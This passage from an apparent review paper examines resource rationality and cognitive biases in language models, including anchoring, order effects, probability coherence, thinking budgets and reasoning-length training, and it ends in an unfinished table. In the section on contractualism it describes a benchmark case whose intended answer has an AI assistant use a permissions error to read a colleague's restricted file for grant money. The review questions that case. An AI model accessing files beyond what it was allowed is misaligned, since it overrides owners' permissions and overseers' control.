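In their first study, the prompt described a real preference, for example that people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a fixed sum in one of the currencies. With a fixed sum of 10, following people's preference doesn't reduce the expected value, and in 37.5% of runs the model took the sum when it was in the favoured currency but not otherwise. With a fixed sum of 5, following the preference halves the expected value, and the figure fell to 17.0%.

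In the second study, the reports were uninformative because people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two currencies equally would. The models still favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before, and this effect also shrank as favouring it became more expensive. Yechiam and Tarabeih examined GPT-4o's explanations and found that in every run it had interpreted the choices as evidence that people preferred the Tenit.

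These results are consistent with imitation, since the models followed a pattern of behaviour that was unrelated to value. But a model that only imitated would copy the behaviour however much money it gave up by doing so. The models copied less as that amount rose, which suggests that they weighed the reported behaviour against expected value. Because the cost was in money rather than computation, the decline doesn't show that a larger thinking budget would reduce the copying.

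In a third study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave language models descriptions of a fictitious experiment on coin-toss gambles, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. Some prompts said the participants were loss-averse, and others said they sought gains. The researchers inferred each model's loss-aversion parameter, λ, from the largest loss it accepted and the smallest it refused. A model with a λ of 1 weighs losses and gains equally. GPT-4o's λ averaged about 1.24 when the participants were loss-averse and 1.07 when they sought gains, and Qwen's averaged 1.74 and 0.93. The results were almost the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

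This time GPT-4o did not clearly copy less when copying cost more. The reports influenced it more when the possible loss was $5, where refusing the gamble gives up 50 cents of expected value, than when the loss was $6, where refusing gives up nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih think GPT-4o was already slightly loss-averse, so its choice was least certain when the loss was $5.

The fourth study gave the models abstracts of real papers that estimate people's loss aversion (λ). GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read an abstract that put λ at 1.96, compared with 1.09 when it had read no paper. It was 1.04 after an abstract co-written by Yechiam that put λ at 1.07. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in language models.

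That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the abstract was partly just following the prompt. All four studies changed the text in the context window, not the training text. They show that models readily adopt behaviour described in their context, but not whether the same papers would have a similar effect if they appeared once among trillions of tokens in pretraining.

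### The claim that the architecture makes bias unavoidable

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the boldest architectural claim, that language models of the usual kind cannot avoid anchoring, a primacy effect (giving extra influence to what comes first) or dependence on input order. They trace all three biases to causal masking, the rule that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

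They measure a token's advantage by the total attention it receives from itself and every later token. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, then in a text of three tokens the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 per layer and the last receives 1/3. From this they derive three theorems.

- Reordering the input must sometimes change the output, so a primacy effect is unavoidable.
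- An anchor that comes before a question must influence the answer, by at least a certain amount of information.
- Removing the effect of order exactly, by averaging the model's answers over all orders, takes n! forward passes for n items.

To test the framework, Wu and colleagues ran 200 anchoring trials on each of 12 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They placed the anchor in different sentences of an eight-sentence text. Earlier anchors had more influence, and an exponential decay curve fitted the averages better (R² = 0.89) than a power law (0.81) or a straight line (0.74). Anchoring rates, published for six of the models, ranged from 38% to 51%.

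The fit is evidence that an anchor's position matters in these models. It doesn't show whether the effect is unavoidable, because any account that gives early text more weight predicts some decline.

Wu and colleagues also ran two experiments on people, with 464 participants after exclusions. In the first (289 people), some read an anchor before the background information and others read it after. Those who read the anchor first gave estimates closer to it, covering 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for the others. In the second (175 people), participants also had to remember either two or six digits. Reading the anchor first had a larger effect when they had to remember six digits, and also in people with less working memory.

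The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 for the first experiment, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that the framework predicted. But dividing the difference between the published averages (0.51 and 0.68) by the typical spread (the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.23) gives an effect size of about 0.79, well above that range.

The predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55 also depends little on the theory. Wu and colleagues calculate it by multiplying a constant κ by 1 − e^(−0.0127 × 4), which is about 0.05. The 0.0127 comes from the language models and the 4 from the capacity of human working memory. To produce that range, κ has to be between 7 and 11, and they set it from earlier experiments on human anchoring, so the prediction for people comes mostly from data on people. A limit on working memory explains the results of the second experiment just as well, without any theorem about masks.

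### What the proofs establish

The first theorem assumes that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. According to the proof, reversing the input must sometimes change the output, because otherwise this assumption would be false. The theorem therefore assumes the dependence on position that it is meant to prove.

In this weak form, the result is true of any useful language model, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but should lead to different outputs. The result also doesn't establish the direction of the bias. Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as any difference in how a model treats an input and its reversal, so a model that always favoured the last item would count as having it.

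A supporting lemma, that earlier tokens always receive more total attention, is also false. Its proof omits a term that is zero only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. Suppose a text has three tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second gives 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The first token receives 1.2 in total and the second receives 1.7. Causal masking allows more tokens to attend to earlier ones, but how much attention the earlier ones receive depends on training.

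The second theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about the anchor reaches the answer. Wu and colleagues estimate the bound by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and an information content of 2 nats, which gives 3.2 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) But each question in their experiment had only two possible anchors, one high and one low, so the anchor carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The answer can't contain more information about the anchor than that, so the estimated bound is more than four times too high. They call it an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the formula itself is wrong, because it counts all the information that attention brings into a token's hidden state as reaching the output. Later layers can discard that information, as they must when a model reads an irrelevant sentence and still answers correctly.

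T5's encoder has no causal mask, so each word of the question can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. If Wu and colleagues are right, T5 should be less prone to anchoring than OLMo, which has the mask. But in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, T5's anchoring scores were about twice OLMo's or higher. The scores are small and vary between seeds, but anchoring evidently doesn't require a causal mask.

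Anchoring also depends on a model's confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models resisted anchors even when the models were wrong, and models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A model would show this pattern if it treated the number in a question as a weak hint. Suppose its own estimate is 100 and the question mentions 200, which it treats as a hint with a margin of error of 100. If the margin of error on its own estimate is 10, the best combined estimate is 101. If that margin is also 100, the best combined estimate is 150.

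In one of Malberg and colleagues' tests, a manager must decide how much of a firm's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and one version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" As with the wheel of fortune, it would be reasonable in ordinary conversation to take the number as a hint. Anchoring of this kind belongs in the "environment" row of the table. This would also help explain why anchoring has outlasted biases such as loss aversion, which is tested with gambles that give all the relevant numbers, so a model can calculate the answer.

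### Models that ignore the order

The third theorem is correct about averaging over every order of the options, which takes K! forward passes for K options, or 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) gives the same formula and calls the number of passes potentially prohibitive. Approximations can take far fewer. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, averaging over 2,500 random orders reduces the typical error to 0.01 even in the worst case, and rotating the options through each position takes K passes.

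Attention in both directions could also remove the effect of order, without averaging. Wu and colleagues mention this option but set it aside because it changes the architecture. They still conclude that exact debiasing provably takes factorial time, and that this makes biased processing resource-rational. The second conclusion fails if there is an unbiased method that needs less computation.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) adapts pretrained models with a new attention mask and new position codes, the numbers that mark each token's position. Egressy and Stühmer prove that the output then doesn't depend on the order of the items in a set. After training, the adapted models performed at least as well as the originals, with the same running time.

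*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that is easy to follow step by step.

1. Every option gets the same position codes, as if each came first.
2. Tokens within an option can draw on earlier tokens of the same option but not on any other option.
3. The text after the options draws on all of them through a weighted sum.

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so rearranging the options leaves the result unchanged, apart from hardware rounding errors. The design needs only one forward pass. It only removes connections and never lets a token draw on a later one, so it keeps the causal mask. It therefore shows that causal masking doesn't force a model to be sensitive to the order of options.

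Some methods need no retraining. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) lets documents attend to each other in both directions and arranges them by the model's attention values instead of their order in the prompt. This improved a Llama 3 model's accuracy at judging pairs of written solutions by 8 to 10 percentage points.

In designs where options can't draw on one another, the network can compare them only in the text that follows. *RoToR* (2025) also points out that a list whose order is otherwise irrelevant may include an item whose position matters, such as "none of the above". It therefore routes each question to either an order-invariant model or the original one, whichever is more confident.

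None of these designs would remove anchoring, because the anchor remains in the text whatever its position. But they show that order effects in today's models follow from design choices that developers can change with little or no extra running time. An analyst who includes such designs in H can't explain order effects as the best available trade-off. That explanation is more plausible if H contains only what an existing model can do, since an operator who can't alter the model may well prefer a slightly biased answer to running 120 passes.

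### Incoherent probabilities as a sign of sampling

The best-developed argument for cost in language models concerns probability judgments. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, for the probability of events such as a rainy or a cold day in England. Each question came separately and the model had to reply with a number alone. The answers should fit together, because for any events A and B,

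P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers broke this rule in the same way as people's answers. Combinations with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero. Combinations with one extra plus term, such as this one, came out too high, and those with two extra came out about twice as high.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. On this model, the judge imagines N instances and counts how often the event happens. Because N is small, the judge doesn't trust the count fully and combines it with a prior that favours middling probabilities. If the true belief is θ and the strength of the prior is β, the average answer is

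(N·θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, every answer is pulled a fifth of the way toward one half.

| Judgment | Belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The beliefs are coherent, since 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0. For the answers, the same calculation gives 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is β/(N + 2β). With 98 samples instead of 8, the figure falls to 0.01. Incoherence would then result from sampling too little, even though each correction toward one half would be reasonable by itself.

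The variation across repeated answers also fits the model. When Zhu and Griffiths asked the same question five times, answers near one half varied most and answers near 0 or 1 varied least, as they do in people. In both model families, the larger language model was more coherent and more consistent, as expected if greater capacity acts like a larger N.

The evidence still only weakly supports an explanation based on cost. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival model in which random noise corrupts the judge's count. Almost anything that pulls answers toward the middle produces the same pattern. A model that always answered 0.5 would produce an extreme version of it, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Answers near 0 or 1 also have less room to vary, whatever produces them.

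It is also unclear what a language model would be sampling. It computes a whole distribution over answers in one pass and, unlike a person imagining rainy days one after another, has no obvious reason to stop at eight instances. Zhu and Griffiths propose a looser link, in which a network trained to predict the next token behaves, under certain assumptions, as if it combined a prior over hidden quantities, such as the chance of rain, with the evidence in the prompt. In that case, the prior comes from training, and the pull toward one half could come from the training text as easily as from limited computation, because people write hedged probabilities and a model could copy them.

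More recent models are considerably more coherent on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records and checked whether their answers obeyed the law of total probability. For example, if a news source is careful with probability 0.6, and its report is true with probability 0.9 when it is careful and 0.5 when it isn't, then the report is true with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse.

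Some of the results don't fit a common pull toward one half. A judge with N = 8 and β = 1, asked separately about three possible faults in a machine, would give probabilities that add up to 1.1 on average instead of 1. Potash found that such sums were correct almost everywhere. All seven models answered the same questions, so a shared pull should have made them err in the same direction, but on average Haiku's direct answers were slightly higher than the calculated ones and those of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were slightly lower.

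In four of the models, including Haiku and Gemini, some of the inconsistency persisted when Potash reworded the questions. More samples would average out the variation between wordings but would not remove this persistent part. The comparison with the earlier study is loose, because Potash's models could reason before answering and had records to work from, whereas Zhu and Griffiths asked for only a numerical forecast. The improvement may therefore come from the kind of question as much as from the newer models.

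## Changing the thinking budget and watching the strategy

A larger thinking budget should weaken a heuristic that a model uses to save computation, but make little difference to one copied from people. Reasoning tokens are the obvious resource to vary, because each one gives the model more serial steps. Several groups have recorded how models reason as problems get harder or budgets get larger, but few have varied the penalty for thinking.

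### How a budget is set

A reasoning model stops thinking by writing an end marker. It predicts the marker like any other token, so training largely determines when the model stops. Developers and users can influence the length of reasoning in four ways.

| Control | When it acts | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Training | Favours whatever length tends to produce correct answers, with no reason to be brief |
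| Length penalty | Training | Makes each token worth writing only if it helps enough |
| Effort setting | Each request | Asks for more or less reasoning; the response depends on what the model learned in training |
| Hard cap | Each request | Cuts the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens |

Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, lists the controls companies offer. OpenAI has an effort setting, Google has offered a token budget for some models, and Anthropic is replacing its token budget with an effort setting. All three charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for visible text.

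In any test of the cost account, it matters whether the control on thinking acts during training or only afterwards. A student who has practised only for three-hour exams and suddenly gets twenty minutes will probably run out of time halfway through the usual method. Similarly, a hard cap may just interrupt a model's strategy. The model can switch to a quicker strategy only if it was trained with different budgets and learned to respond to them. The cleanest experiment would therefore be to train copies of one model under different length penalties and compare the strategies they learn.

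### From testing pairs to eliminating them

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models change strategy without any such penalty. Each problem lists several variables, which can be 0 or 1, and the outcomes of a set of trials. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a logical function, such as "both are 1", and the model has to find the pair.

One strategy tests pairs one at a time against all the trials. The other goes through the trials one at a time and eliminates the pairs that each one contradicts. Testing requires remembering only the current pair, while elimination requires remembering every pair not yet eliminated.

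Which strategy is quicker depends on the function. Suppose the outcome depends on two of 16 variables, which gives 120 possible pairs, and the function is "both are 1". If the outcome is 1 in a trial where eight variables are 1, both members of the pair must be among those eight, so reading that one row leaves 28 possible pairs. If the function is "exactly one is 1", known as XOR, the same trial leaves 64 pairs and doesn't rule out any variable.

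Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 problems covering ten functions, with 3 to 16 variables. They gave the problems to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, one trained to reason at length and one trained mainly to follow instructions. Another language model labelled the strategy in each response, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

All four models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models hardly at all. R1 was almost always correct on every function, but V3 became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the number of variables grew. When V3 had to answer without writing reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to near chance or zero.

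The number of pairs and the number of trials predicted the strategy only weakly. A regression on both had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average. A regression on the number of pairs alone had a pseudo R² of 0.147. Pseudo R² tends to be lower than ordinary R², and errors in the labels would lower it further, but most of the variation in strategy remains unexplained.

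Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length. The direction of the shift fits this conclusion, as does the exception for XOR, where elimination rules out fewer pairs. But they neither varied how heavily computation counted against a strategy nor calculated which strategy was best for each problem. They inferred that elimination was worth the extra computation where the models used it and not where they didn't. Because they left the weight on computation open, the same reasoning could have justified almost any pattern.

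If a reasoner drops each pair at its first contradiction, testing pairs one at a time takes no more checks than eliminating them one at a time. Elimination saves work only when a single trial removes many pairs at once, and calculating the optimum means weighing that saving against the tokens needed to keep the list of surviving pairs. Neither strategy is a heuristic in the strict sense, since both can use all the data.

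Imitation could also explain the shift, since all four models learned from human text, and written solutions to logic puzzles often use elimination when there are many possibilities. Hu and colleagues mention another possibility, that long reasoning reflects the difficulty of tracking intermediate results through attention.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison on a different task, measuring people and models against near-optimal policies for gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning was the main factor in strong performance and brought large gains in drawing conclusions. Such a comparison shows how far an agent falls short of the best policy, but it supports a claim about resource use only if the policy also accounts for the resources that thinking takes.

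### When the budget does change

More direct evidence comes from nudges, which change how options are presented but not the options themselves, for example by preselecting one as the default. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more reasoning can make the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, as we would expect if models follow nudges to save computation. But the effect appeared only in those models, and they remained somewhat sensitive.

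The improvement was also expensive. With a default present, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. An agent that pays for its own tokens might do well to follow a default that someone knowledgeable chose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, cost about three times as much to run with a default as without one, possibly because it reasoned about the default.

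An effort setting does not always change how much a model thinks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem. The average number of reasoning tokens was almost the same at every setting on arithmetic and changed only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit that the models rarely reach. But OpenAI describes it as an instruction in the prompt that lengthens reasoning on average, so the explanation is uncertain. Researchers who want to vary the thinking budget should check token counts to confirm that the setting changed them.

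Elsewhere, higher effort does lead to more thinking. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's cost on a set of difficult science questions at high effort and 85.5% at the next effort level up. If the other costs stayed the same, spending on reasoning rose by about 80%. The typical gain in accuracy from higher effort was small.

Models can sometimes do equally well with less thinking. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that making a small model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" shortened its responses by about 1,000 tokens and barely changed its accuracy. Those words had apparently added length without much useful computation, so a model that uses many tokens may not have needed a laborious strategy.

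Parallel attempts can also replace serial thought. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a model skip its thinking stage and try each problem several times, then used an automatic checker to identify valid proofs. On a set of formal mathematics problems, this solved 36.4% using about 190,000 tokens in total, while a single attempt with full thinking solved 34.8%, used 744,000 tokens and took more than six times as long. An agent with plenty of parallel hardware should prefer this strategy when it can check answers easily.

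### Six problems and one budget

So far the model has faced one problem at a time, so the tokens it spent had no other use. When several problems share a budget, spending tokens on one has an opportunity cost, the λ of Equation 3. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 300 problems in each of three domains: mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. It divides each domain's problems into 50 contests of six, with three easy, two medium and one hard problem in random order. Difficulty is based on the number of tokens that reference models naturally used, and the models being tested aren't given this information.

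Wang and colleagues first measured how much thinking each model used on a contest without a limit, then gave it 20% or 80% of that amount. They also ran the model on each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels, and recorded how often it succeeded. They used these success rates to calculate which division of the contest budget would have solved the most problems. Each of the six problems could get one of the five budget levels or nothing, which gives 46,656 possible divisions, few enough to check them all.

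The table shows the average number of problems, out of six, that the models solved without tools across the three domains. It includes four of the six flagship models in the paper's main results, the ones that ran with reasoning switched on.

| Model | 20% budget, actual | 20% budget, best division | 80% budget, actual | 80% budget, best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 3.30 | 4.78 |
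| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 4.24 |

The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran with thinking disabled because the researchers could not read those models' reasoning, so we can learn less about reasoning budgets from their results. At the 20% level, for example, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens to answer six abstract reasoning problems. Across all six models, with and without tools, the best division matched or beat the actual score in all 72 comparisons and beat it in 71.

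The gap overstates how badly the models chose. The calculation uses success rates that a contestant couldn't know in advance, and it picks the highest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true success rate were 50% at each of two budget levels, the better of two five-run averages would average about 62%. At the 80% budget, dividing tokens equally also beat the models' own choices, for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract and four according to its results section. This comparison also overstates the models' shortfall, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 solo attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

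The effect of order is harder to explain away. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the problems were in random order. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the tokens, depending on the model; an equal share would have been 16.7%. The models seem to have worked through the list in order until the budget ran low, rather than looking for the easy problems first, as a contestant who wanted the most correct answers would.

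In the version with tools, Wang and colleagues required three models to attempt every problem once before returning to any. This rule helped all three on programming problems, raising the number DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved from 2.60 to 4.10. On mathematics and abstract reasoning, it helped some models and hurt others, probably because a short attempt on these problems revealed less about whether more work would help.

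These results limit what we can conclude from the variable-pair problems, because a model may choose a suitable method within one problem and still divide its effort badly between problems. One plausible reason is that training usually rewards each problem separately, so using more tokens on one doesn't reduce the reward available from another.

### Token counts and human response times

Other studies compare how models and people distribute their effort over the same problems. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the number of tokens DeepSeek's R1 wrote with people's response times on seven tasks. Hu and Wang report that the correlation between the two averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across task averages.

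Some of this agreement could come from question length, since longer questions take people longer to read and give the model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, where length and response time correlated at 0.67. After removing the effect of length, the relationship between response time and reasoning tokens was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used tasks with made-up words, found that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but found no general match across models.

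Hu and Wang found that the correlations were almost the same at all three effort settings. They had noted that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change how much the models write, so by their own criterion this result is weak evidence about the thinking budget. In arithmetic, features that make sums harder for people, such as a third number to add, made the models write more in 47 of 48 comparisons. Having to carry reliably slowed people on sums written in digits but not on sums written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

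Even a very high correlation would not show that people and models use the same heuristic. In the variable-pair problems, one reasoner might test every pair, taking one step for each, while another might read each variable's value once per trial and eliminate candidates as it goes.

| Variables | Trials | Steps if testing every pair | Steps if reading every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
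| 8 | 5 | 28 | 40 |
| 16 | 7 | 120 | 112 |

The two columns correlate at more than 0.99 on the logarithmic scales these studies use, although the strategies differ. Both reasoners take longer because the problem has grown, so a shared ordering of difficulty mainly reflects the problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar correlation for decisions about moderating online content, and likewise warns that such results establish no connection between the underlying algorithms.

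Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people and five reasoning models all spent longer on harder problems. But among attempts at the same problem, people spent less time on the wrong ones than on the right ones, while the models used more tokens on the wrong ones.

The difference makes sense if people have other uses for their time and the models don't. Someone who expects to fail can save time by giving up, whereas a model with no length penalty loses nothing by continuing. Wang's result doesn't establish that explanation, since people may also fail because they answered too quickly, and models may write more because they have become confused. It does show that two agents can find the same problems hard and still stop thinking for different reasons.

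Other evidence suggests that training affects how models allocate effort. Hu and Wang describe a study in which smaller models learned to reason by copying the written reasoning of larger ones. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 in the larger models, which had learned through reinforcement learning, but only 0.34 in the smaller ones. Copying the reasoning text evidently didn't transfer the whole policy for deciding how much to write.

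### Problems where thinking hurts

Extra thought can make an answer worse, in people as well as in models, though the calculations so far assume that it helps or, at worst, wastes tokens. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared language models answering directly with models reasoning step by step. It used six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words.

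On three of the tasks, the models did worse as well.

- In one, the model reads strings of letters produced by hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.
- In another, the model has to recognize a face among similar ones. People do worse at this after describing the face in words.
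- In the last, the model learns to classify items by a rule that has exceptions, although another feature identifies every item exactly. With reasoning, GPT-4o needed about four times as many passes through the items to learn them all, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule.

On the other three tasks, reasoning did not reliably hurt the models, and sometimes helped. In one, the models chose between apartments with long lists of features. People who deliberate about such a choice may do worse because they can't keep all the features in mind, but a model has them all in its context window. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that human results carry over to models only when models share the limit behind those results. The same argument applies to heuristics in resource-rational analysis.

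*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the same problems with longer reasoning and found that accuracy fell on several of them. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, plus an unneeded probability about the variety of apple. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned longer. When predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned longer relied less on study hours, the sensible cue, and more on weaker cues such as sleep and stress. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

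The grades task resembles the earlier comparison between take-the-best and regression on scarce data, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use weak cues. A quick rule can therefore work better even when the model has no need to save tokens. This complicates the test at the start of this section, because a model that keeps a heuristic under a larger budget may be imitating people or may have learned that more thought doesn't help.

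These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, and later training may have removed some of the failures. The general point applies to any agent whose extra computation can add errors as well as remove them.

### Training a model to stop

A developer can build the trade-off into training. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation, a standard idea in metareasoning that compares the improvement from thinking with its cost. In simplified form,

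reward = log P(correct answer, with reasoning) − log P(correct answer, without reasoning) − cost(length of reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to an easy question a probability of 0.90 without reasoning and 0.95 with it, so its natural log probability rises by 0.05. On a harder question, reasoning raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, a log gain of 2.08. If the penalty for reasoning is 0.5 in both cases, the rewards for reasoning are −0.45 and 1.58, so the model should answer the easy question immediately and reason about the hard one.

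In each round of training, the model writes several pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers fine-tune it on the ones that receive the highest reward. In tests on three models, the method used 20% to 37% fewer tokens than two common ways of getting models to reason, with about the same accuracy.

This training supplies the explicit penalty for thinking that the variable-pair study lacked. De Sabbata and colleagues measured how much the models wrote and how accurate they were, so their result shows that models can learn when to think, but not which heuristics they use when they think less. Combining the two studies would give a better test. Researchers could train copies of a model on the variable-pair problems with different penalties, calculate the best strategy for each, and check whether the copies switch strategies when the best strategy changes.

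The method also needs a correct answer to compute the reward. For questions without an agreed answer, a developer first has to decide what counts as a good one.

### Cheap rules and simulated bargains

That difficulty is central to Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which applies the trade-off to moral decisions. Contractualism is the view that the right action is the one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Consulting everyone, or even simulating the negotiation, takes a lot of time and computation, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should choose between methods that approximate the agreement at different prices. One formulation is

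choose the method m that maximizes E[ Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m) ]

Here Δu₁ is the first person's gain from the resulting arrangement, and so on for all N people. C(m) measures the resources the method uses, including computation and the effort of asking people what they want. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. For two people, gains of 3 and 4 give 12, while gains of 10 and 0.5 give 5.

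Levine and colleagues tested the idea with easy and hard stories. In one easy story, a stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down his absent neighbour's drains. In a hard one, the stranger offers a million dollars to replace one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. Following the rule against damaging other people's property gives the intended answer in the easy story but not in the hard one, where the neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share of the money. The researchers wrote 130 such stories to develop the prompts. The main test used another 240, about AI agents, half easy and half hard.

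Four models received each story with one of four prompts. The models were R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

| Prompt | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Very few | Fairly high, but lower on hard cases |
| Find the relevant rule and apply it | Few | High on easy cases, low on hard ones |
| Simulate a negotiation between those affected | Most | Nearly perfect on both |
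| Choose between the rule and the negotiation | In between | High on easy cases, with the negotiation used more often on hard ones |

The prompt that let models choose told them to apply a rule if the situation was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. It helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four models, most.

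Selecting a method should save more tokens in ordinary use than in this test. Choosing well avoids at most half of the negotiations when half of the cases are hard, but up to 95% when only one case in twenty is. The model still has to use some tokens to tell the cases apart.

The accuracy scores are less informative than they look. Levine and colleagues counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one. A model could therefore score perfectly with a crude heuristic such as "allow it if the benefit is huge and the harm is small". The negotiation prompt also told models to treat the simulated agreement as the moral answer and to ignore other ideas about rights or virtue. The correct answers came from the same standard, so near-perfect accuracy partly shows that the models followed instructions.

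Whether an agent should run a simulation also depends on how often the simulation is wrong. In one hard case, an AI research assistant finds that a permissions error lets it read a colleague's restricted file, which would help to win a $1 million grant. The colleague can't be reached, and the intended answer is to read the file. An agent that overestimates the benefit or misjudges what the colleague would accept could use the same argument to break a rule it should have followed. The possible damage from such mistakes should be weighed along with the tokens the simulation uses. If that damage is large enough, the simple rule can be the better choice even in the unusual, high-stakes cases where models were prompted to abandon it.

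## Recalculating when the agent has tools and external memory

A language model connected to a search engine can look up an answer instead of answering at once or thinking for longer. A tool is any program a model can call by writing a request, such as a calculator, a search engine or a command that opens a file. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. Each tool adds procedures to the set H in Equation 3, so the best heuristic may change when a tool is added.

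People also use their surroundings to save mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task requires the mind to process, so that it takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting your head to look at a crooked picture and setting a reminder on a phone. The paper explains offloading mainly through metacognition, people's judgments about their own thinking.

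### Looking again or remembering

Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, measured how small an inconvenience is enough to change how much people rely on looking rather than remembering. Students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen. Grey boxes covered the pattern, the supply of blocks and the workspace, and a student could uncover only one at a time. In the last of three experiments, six groups of 16 to 18 students had to wait different lengths of time before each look at the pattern.

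| Wait before the pattern appears | Looks per pattern | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
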